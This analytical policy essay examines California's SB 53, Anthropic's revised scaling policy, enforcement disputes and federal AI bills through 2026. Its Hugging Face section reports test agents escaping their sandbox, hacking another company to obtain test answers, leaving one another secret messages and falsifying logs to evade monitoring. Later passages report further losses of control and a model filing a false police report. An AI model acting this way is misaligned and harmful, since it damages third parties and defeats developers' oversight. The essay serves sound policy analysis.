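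Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for a company that could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could use its escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They thought this last option was best. They also reported Anthropic's argument that the old policy distorted its judgment, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger enormous costs or a pause.

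They had substantial doubts, though, and thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. Pausing hurts a company, so it is a credible signal that the danger is real, whereas a report that admits high risk but justifies the release anyway will attract much less attention. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It could have made easy promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They did note that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

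Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher. Its main point is that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". The old escape clause already allowed something close to this, but Williams and Freund point out that many people had understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them.

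They also argued that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation. If competition stops careful labs from adopting a safeguard alone, a law could add the most by requiring it of everyone, but sponsors who base their bills on existing practice couldn't say that labs already do it. The argument from existing practice works best for duties that a lab can take on without a law and still compete.

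### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes:

- Version 3.1, on April 2, clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that Anthropic might pause even when its policy didn't require it.
- Version 3.2, on April 29, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and gave it a veto over Anthropic's choice of reviewer.
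- Version 3.3, on May 26, rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4, on July 8, changed the threshold for automated research again and revised the rules on who sees unredacted Risk Reports.

Some of these changes strengthened the policy. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to get an outside review only if a model had crossed the automated research threshold and the company had heavily redacted the report. The Trust can now ask for a review at any time. Anthropic must also disclose each redaction.

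Other changes are harder to judge. The weapons threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. It now covers models that can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which sounds like a higher bar. But the weapons used to have to be far more harmful than COVID-19, and now they only have to be about as harmful.

The July change to the research threshold has clearer consequences because that threshold determines when Anthropic's most demanding plans apply. A technical redefinition can therefore postpone a whole set of safeguards. Under the July version, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement,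 which it has found difficult to define. The July version also guarantees that at least 200 employees can read fully unredacted reports, where the earlier version guaranteed this to all regular staff.

Anthropic has been following through on the new publications. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's case on misaligned models in numbered claims and includes a section on the argument's limitations. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reports meeting one goal almost three months early. It had promised to build an internal method of finding ways around its weapons filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. Anthropic itself set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result. But outsiders have begun to push back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers METR's questions about the methodology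 of the Risk Reports.

### The voluntary policy and the legal one

To comply with SB 53, Anthropic uses a document separate from these versions, its Frontier Compliance Framework. It published the framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to explain how it would comply.

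Anthropic says it wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the dangers it considers most important, without expanding it to cover every legal obligation. In that policy, "catastrophic risk" means something like a threat to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, while SB 53's definition also covers much smaller disasters.

As a result, the legal document covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy. Version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this. It also dropped references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously kept under assessment. In July 2026 Anthropic still listed all of these in its description of the compliance framework. It could hardly have removed them, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk names nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks.

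The next table shows which of Anthropic's promises California can enforce under SB 53.

| Promise | Document | Does SB 53 make it enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow its published approach to testing models, applying safeguards, protecting weights and handling incidents | Compliance framework | Yes |
| Keep at least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Voluntary policy | Only if the compliance framework includes the same promise |
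| Delay a model when clearly ahead, or when all close rivals are safer | Voluntary policy | Only if the compliance framework includes the same promise |
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Voluntary policy | No, though SB 53 separately requires a shorter public summary with each new model |
| Meet the Roadmap's goals | Voluntary policy | No |
| Pay for a roughly yearly outside check that it followed the policy's procedures | Voluntary policy | No |

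These answers assume a court would not count the voluntary policy as a second legal framework. If Anthropic failed to publish a Risk Report on time and said so, California would probably have no case.

February's rewrite appears to have left Anthropic's compliance framework unchanged. Anthropic presented the rewrite as a change to its voluntary policy, and mentioned the framework only as one of the public documents through which it meets the new laws. Between December and July, Anthropic added harmful manipulation to its description of the framework and removed nothing. SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, but the EU's code of practice does, and Anthropic also uses the framework for legal requirements other than SB 53's.

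Keeping the promise to pause in a separate document made little difference to Anthropic's ability to withdraw it. SB 53 lets a company remove even a promise in its legal framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published both on the day the change took effect, so it could still have removed the promise in February if version 2.2 of its voluntary policy had been its legal framework. The separate document does protect the company when it breaks a voluntary promise. If version 2.2 had been the legal framework, Anthropic would have risked a penalty from January 1 for breaking the promise to pause.

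When Anthropic released the compliance framework, it said the law ensured that labs' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". That was accurate, but a lab could still abandon them openly.

### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment is easier to violate than a vague one. The dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 showed that clear drafting also matters.

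Anthropic's experience suggests that the problem can arise without a law. Its old policy carried no legal penalty, but crossing a high threshold would have been so expensive that the company had an incentive not to declare it, and a fine would add to that pressure. This is a reasonable argument for letting a company describe its risks honestly in one document without triggering consequences set out in another. But the company could then describe a serious risk accurately and do nothing about it.

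But SB 53 also makes it harder for labs to retreat from their commitments without anyone noticing. Two changes Anthropic made in 2025 show why this could matter. In March, it dropped a promise to define its tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. The policy's changelog records the decision, but on its updates page Anthropic described that version as "minor updates" and did not mention the dropped promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and later added a clarification that a linked document comparing the two versions did discuss it.

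In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to its systems. It called the revision minor and argued that the few people able to steal a model this way did not significantly affect the risk, since the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

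A company that made either change to its SB 53 framework today would have to publish a justification if the change was material. The company judges materiality first, and may not explain a change it considers minor. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the changes. In both 2025 cases, Anthropic had already published the new text, which let journalists and other outsiders find what had changed. SB 53 gives outsiders the same opportunity with companies that would not have published their changes voluntarily, though it allows 30 days for publication. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets an earlier deadline, the date a new version takes effect.

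So far, little evidence suggests that legal liability caused companies to weaken their promises. None of the reasons Anthropic gave for its February rewrite concerned SB 53. Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if its competitors relax theirs also predate the law. Anthropic broadened its own in October 2024. In an April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition explains these clauses better than fear of enforcement by California's attorney general does.

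Within weeks of Anthropic's rewrite, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like Risk Reports. Stelling and colleagues' scores from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, provide a baseline for testing that prediction. Researchers could score the same companies' later frameworks against the same criteria to see whether precise commitments disappeared after the law made them enforceable. They would also need to score voluntary policies separately, because otherwise a company that had moved its ambitious promises into another document would appear to have abandoned them.

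### Voluntary steps beyond the law

In late 2026, labs also did more than the law required. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but can't veto their reports. In 2025, METR had only fifteen days with the OpenAI models it tested. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that METR and three other organizations would assess its work from inside the company, each within an agreed scope. OpenAI also began requiring safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

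On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safety work. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could catch up. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because a company that stopped alone might fall behind, yet it has now delayed its work alone without having promised to. The delay is short, and Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, but it shows that a company's policy can be a poor guide to its conduct, which may be more or less cautious than the policy.

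Amodei attributes such steps partly to a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, but OpenAI's arrangement with outside assessors, a month after Anthropic's, is consistent with it. The same influence could also lower standards if other companies copied Anthropic's weaker promises, which was Williams and Freund's concern.

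SB 53 did not require any of these steps, and a company could reverse most of them without violating it. Anthropic could end METR's access or resume training early, as long as it told the truth and had not promised otherwise in its compliance framework. It would still have to publish that framework, cover nuclear weapons in it, follow it and disclose any material change within 30 days. The law therefore requires a company to have a safety plan that covers certain subjects and to keep a public record of how the plan changes. The company can still move its danger thresholds, loosen its safeguards and decide whether to pause.

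## What have the codified duties achieved since January 2026?

SB 53's duties have applied for eleven months. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing the act that the Carnegie Endowment published in November, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 tries to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. A fair test of its first year is therefore how much the state and the public learned because of it.

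Several people who worked on the guide have since taken jobs with the organizations it concerns. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-author, works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. All three finished their work on the guide before they moved. Cuéllar also helped lead the California Report, which first proposed the "trust but verify" approach, so he was partly assessing his own idea.

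### What outsiders can see

Anthropic published a framework to comply with SB 53 in December 2025, and OpenAI has kept its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also published a system card when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. But METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks before the law took effect, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been writing long system cards for years. Most of these documents would probably exist without SB 53.

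The law should matter more for companies that had published little, but there is little evidence about those companies. At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If the chair of the committee that analyzed the bill couldn't tell after seven months, an ordinary reader of company websites is unlikely to be able to.

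ARI, an advocacy group, predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It pointed out that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, which may limit the number of tips.

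Nobody has settled how complete a framework must be, either. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors write that California, as it begins to implement the act, still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the policy should cover, and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

Incident reports are even harder for outsiders to assess because they are confidential. CalMatters (2025) explained that the public cannot get them through records requests, and that even the versions shared with the legislature and the governor may contain redactions. The California Legislature required the Office of Emergency Services to send it and the governor annual reports with anonymized and aggregated information, starting in January 2027. For now, outsiders can't tell whether the office received any incident reports in 2026.

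Supporters of the law still think it was the right place to begin. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Carnegie authors call SB 53 "a critical first step" but want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Two disputes in 2026 showed that both still need much work.

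### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning OpenAI thought it capable enough to help cause significant harm.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, then accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

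OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had explained the intended meaning in the model's system card. On that reading, the framework requires the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

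The Midas Project disputed the reading and the facts. It argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

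The disagreement shows why a text is hard to enforce when the regulated company wrote it. A court can interpret an unclear statute by looking at how legislators described it while they were passing it, but the best evidence of what an unclear company framework meant is often the company's current explanation. Courts commonly read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and the attorney general could ask them to treat frameworks the same way. But SB 53 doesn't require this, and a company facing a penalty could argue that the ambiguity should be resolved in its favor.

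OpenAI also supplied most of the facts. It chose the tests for autonomy, ran them and had its own staff interpret the results. To contradict OpenAI in court, the state would have to rely on public benchmarks, outside experts or whatever documents it could obtain.

Even if the Midas Project was right, SB 53 would not necessarily have led to safer conduct, because OpenAI could lawfully have rewritten the sentence and then gone ahead without the safeguards. The group stressed this point, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

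Because of the law, OpenAI had to defend its conduct as lawful in February. The company had published both kinds of document before 2026, and a watchdog could have compared them then, but a mismatch would have brought only some bad publicity.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI nine months later over a different event.

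### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, to get the answers to the test. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

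The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to Mission Local, around 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined in. OpenAI did not notice. In a letter to Altman, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts wrote that OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

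Most of what the public knows about the event comes from disclosures that SB 53 did not require. Hugging Face published a technical account. OpenAI disclosed the attack and let two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The two groups could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Calvin thought they did a good job but said their report left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

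Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The table compares the public facts with the act's four kinds of critical safety incident.

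| Reportable incident | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured | The agents broke into another company's systems, and nobody reported an injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | An autonomous cyberattack is the right kind of event, but it caused nothing close to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
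| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three kinds are fairly clear. The lost-control case is the most striking, because the event matched the ordinary meaning of the words and missed only the injury requirement.

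The fourth category does not require an injury, and the state's position on it is open to question. Mission Local reported that METR found the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. That looks like an attempt to get around monitoring. The act excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to provoke deception.

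The state could still have concluded, under the last part of the definition, that the deception didn't show "materially increased catastrophic risk". A reasonable person might disagree, given that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company without their developer noticing. The act contains no method for measuring the increase. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services answered more generally that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

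Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the act passed. The legislature had therefore required reports only for incidents more serious than any that had yet happened. This makes some sense if the only aim is to tell the government about disasters, but less if the act is supposed to collect evidence before a disaster, because near misses are the most useful evidence available.

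### The laws that attorneys general used instead

In a letter to OpenAI dated August 3, the Iowa Attorney General and the others wrote that the company might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. They told it to preserve eleven kinds of record and to make sure no employee suffered for reporting wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop the type of test that had led to the attack until it could show it could run such tests responsibly.

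None of the fifteen signatories came from California, New York or Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws. They relied on general statutes to ask for a stop to testing, which SB 53 gives no official the power to order. The letter couldn't compel a stop either, but the Alabama Attorney General (2026), one of the signatories, soon went further and announced a subpoena on August 24.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that the company received an investigative subpoena around the start of October. Bonta also had leverage from a binding agreement OpenAI had signed with the state in 2025 to restructure. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California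 attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a digest of Politico's reporting.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws in its caption, the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

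The last two allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which forbids large developers from breaking their own frameworks or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The older laws may suit the case better. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can challenge a misleading statement about security without showing that it concerned a risk of 50 deaths. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 provides for civil penalties. A breach of SB 53 might still help the state show that OpenAI acted unlawfully under the Unfair Competition Law.

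The investigation has also revealed information that SB 53 had not. California Attorney General Bonta reports that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta says the company has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about and has answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Even with subpoena powers, then, an attorney general is struggling to get the information. Requiring developers to report incidents would save the state much of that effort.

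Private groups have also turned to the Unfair Competition Law, since only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. On November 12 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that AI companies were investigating thousands of events in which models had acted without human control. In one, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. In another, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database. The suit treats Anthropic like its competitors, although legislators had used Anthropic's practices as a template.

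### OpenAI asks for a broader law

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had not supported until Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* described OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the act.

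OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Its proposal would require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI proposed defining the conduct to look for narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

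This definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack and would probably fit the Australian case too. It would leave out agents that took over OpenAI's own systems, because no third party was involved, and the false report to the Philadelphia police, because sending a false tip doesn't require getting past a security control. OpenAI's proposal would close little more than the gap its own incident had exposed.

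Calvin welcomed the request anyway. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that hearing it from OpenAI helps. But he found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved while the bill was pending. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier, some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider thought OpenAI also gained from the publicity, because it could describe its unreleased models as frighteningly capable and then take credit for slowing them down.

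The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and the state did not adopt it in time. On September 18, Newsom ordered agencies to draft recommendations on subjects including broader incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Two months later, broader reporting was still only a recommendation (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New California laws normally take effect the following January, so the reporting gap could last through 2027 unless legislators use a faster procedure.

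### Where the gap came from

The legislature had no company practice to copy for incident reporting, so a critic of codification can't easily blame the gap there on copying what companies do.

Company practice may have had an indirect influence. Labs wrote system cards for models they were about to release, and SB 53's public reports follow the same schedule, so the public learns little from them about a model still in testing. But other parts of SB 53 already apply to models inside the company. A framework must cover the risks of internal use, and the definition of an incident doesn't depend on whether the model is on sale. If an OpenAI agent had injured someone during the July test, the company would have had to report it. The injury requirement therefore did more to exclude the attack than the model's unreleased status did. OpenAI seems to see the law's limited coverage of unreleased models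 as the problem, since it asked the state to extend the law to training and evaluation.

Part of the injury requirement came from bargaining over the bill. The legislature narrowed certain categories of incident to those that cause harm, and the San Francisco Public Press reported at the time that one of the weakened provisions had required companies to report hacking even when nobody was physically hurt. Restoring that provision might not have been enough to cover the July attack, because it appears to correspond to the category on access to a developer's own model, and in July the developer's model did the hacking. To cover the attack clearly, the legislature would have had to remove the injury requirement from the loss-of-control category.

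SB 53 could have defined reportable incidents more broadly. The San Francisco Public Press contrasted it with New York's RAISE Act, which at the time required a report even when an incident had only the potential to cause serious harm. New York's legislators had passed that requirement even though no lab had set a precedent for it.

Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack because it would have given the state several ways to act. He is running for Congress and has an interest in showing that Newsom's veto was a mistake, but his claim is plausible, since the bill would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Calvin was more careful, telling Mission Local that under SB 1047 the state could have started to set up mandatory audits and require companies to prevent such losses of control, but he did not say that this would have stopped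 the attack.

The main cause was probably the legislature's decision to tie reports to physical harm or catastrophe. Legislators may have found that decision easier because they had no existing practice to point to. The same definition will apply in New York from January 2027, because legislators there dropped their broader wording when they rewrote the RAISE Act.

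## What changes when the labs draft the legislation themselves?

Between 2025 and 2026 Anthropic went from supplying the examples for frontier AI bills to writing legislative text. It proposed a transparency law in July 2025 and a much broader framework in June 2026. That autumn it circulated a draft federal bill among congressional offices. A lab that drafts legislation can propose duties that no company performs yet, giving sponsors something to cite besides existing practice. It can also propose limits on what governments may demand of it, and Anthropic's draft did both.

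### The 2025 proposal

In spring 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against it. Amodei also opposed the ban publicly and argued for transparency rules instead, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 (Obsolete, *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*).

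In July, Anthropic proposed requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, and making it illegal for them to lie about following their frameworks. Anthropic already published both, so the only new element for the company was legal liability. The proposal did not require developers to protect model weights, which Anthropic was already doing.

### The 2026 framework

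By June 2026 Anthropic had decided that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", as it wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposed rules for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Some of the proposed duties matched Anthropic's own policy at the time, and others went well beyond it.

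| Proposed duty | Anthropic's own policy in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a risk report at least every six months | Already promised, every three to six months |
| Regularly have an independent evaluator review the risk report and publish the review | Required only in some cases, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked |
| Certify compliance to a government agency every year | No equivalent, though it paid for a roughly yearly outside check of its procedures |
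| Accept fines that grow with global revenue and repeated violations | No equivalent |
| Accept a government's power to block or restrict a dangerous model | No equivalent |

The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish its view of whether the developer had judged the risk correctly. This review would be more demanding than the Illinois compliance audit.

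Anthropic was less definite about blocking models and gave legislators a list of options. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court first, or bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

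The framework also recommended that Congress preempt state law only if the federal regime matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Even then, federal law would displace only state rules on the same functions, and courts would resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states.

Anthropic still based its definition of a critical safety incident on California's SB 53, dropping the law's injury requirement for stolen weights but keeping it for loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face a month later would therefore have been as hard to fit into Anthropic's definition as into SB 53's.

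The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described the framework as an attempt to set the terms of the debate while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting in court with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk. These circumstances give Anthropic reasons to want influence over the rules, but they don't weaken its June proposals. Anthropic said the power to block models should go beyond both existing law and the bills then before Congress.

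### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal at the time was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. It combined rules for frontier models with measures on subjects such as the workforce and AI-assisted fraud. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification among the draft's frontier rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but industry, labor and civil society groups objected to it.

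Preemption was a large part of the problem with the draft, even though the three-year bar on state regulation would have expired automatically (IAPP, *A view from DC*). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state laws (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

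In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which limits preemption to three subjects but no longer sets an end date for it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three more sponsors from both parties and shows the bill pending in committee.

The bill keeps much of SB 53's structure, including the published framework, the report with each new model and the 30 days to justify a material change. It goes further on incident reporting and penalties. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, and stolen weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If Halden, the invented developer, ran its faulty filter for 60 days, it could owe up to $60 million.

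Large developers would need a yearly outside audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. The very largest would also need a licensed evaluator to judge whether the frameworks and safeguards were good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. No state law contains such a standard. But if the evaluator found that a developer failed the test, the developer would only have to explain what it had done or would do about the evaluator's recommendations. The government could stop the model only if the risk was also imminent.

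### The leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16. According to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese business site Huxiu, an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected the June framework. But on four central points, the draft was weaker than both the framework and the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
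|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act as evaluator | Someone with no financial interest in the developer; government should set standards and explore licensing | For the very largest developers, organizations licensed by the Commerce Department | Organizations that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model, and on what proof | An agency, directly or through a court, for instance after an evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal court, if Commerce proves a foreseeable and imminent risk |
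| Can an agency raise standards? | Yes, within limits | Yes, for frameworks and evaluators | No |
| Which state laws would it displace? | None, unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Developers' duties on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | The same, plus state action to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Transformer, an AI policy newsletter), compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act in detail. Hashim quotes a public post in which Bullock wrote that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly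 compliance audits, so the more important difference is that a government could refuse or revoke a license.

The sharpest dispute was over blocking. Under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order that took effect as soon as the developer received it. The Secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this in an emergency. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A provisional order could last at most 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. A court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

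Anthropic's draft reversed the sequence by requiring Commerce to persuade a federal court before anyone had to stop using the model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

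These designs differ mainly in whom a mistake would harm. If the government stopped a safe model under the FRONTIER Act, its developer could lose 45 days of sales before a final order, or about $1.2 billion for a model that earned $10 billion a year. If a court took 45 days to stop a dangerous model under Anthropic's draft, the public would be exposed to the danger in the meantime. A law that covers only imminent catastrophes should probably accept a higher risk of stopping safe models.

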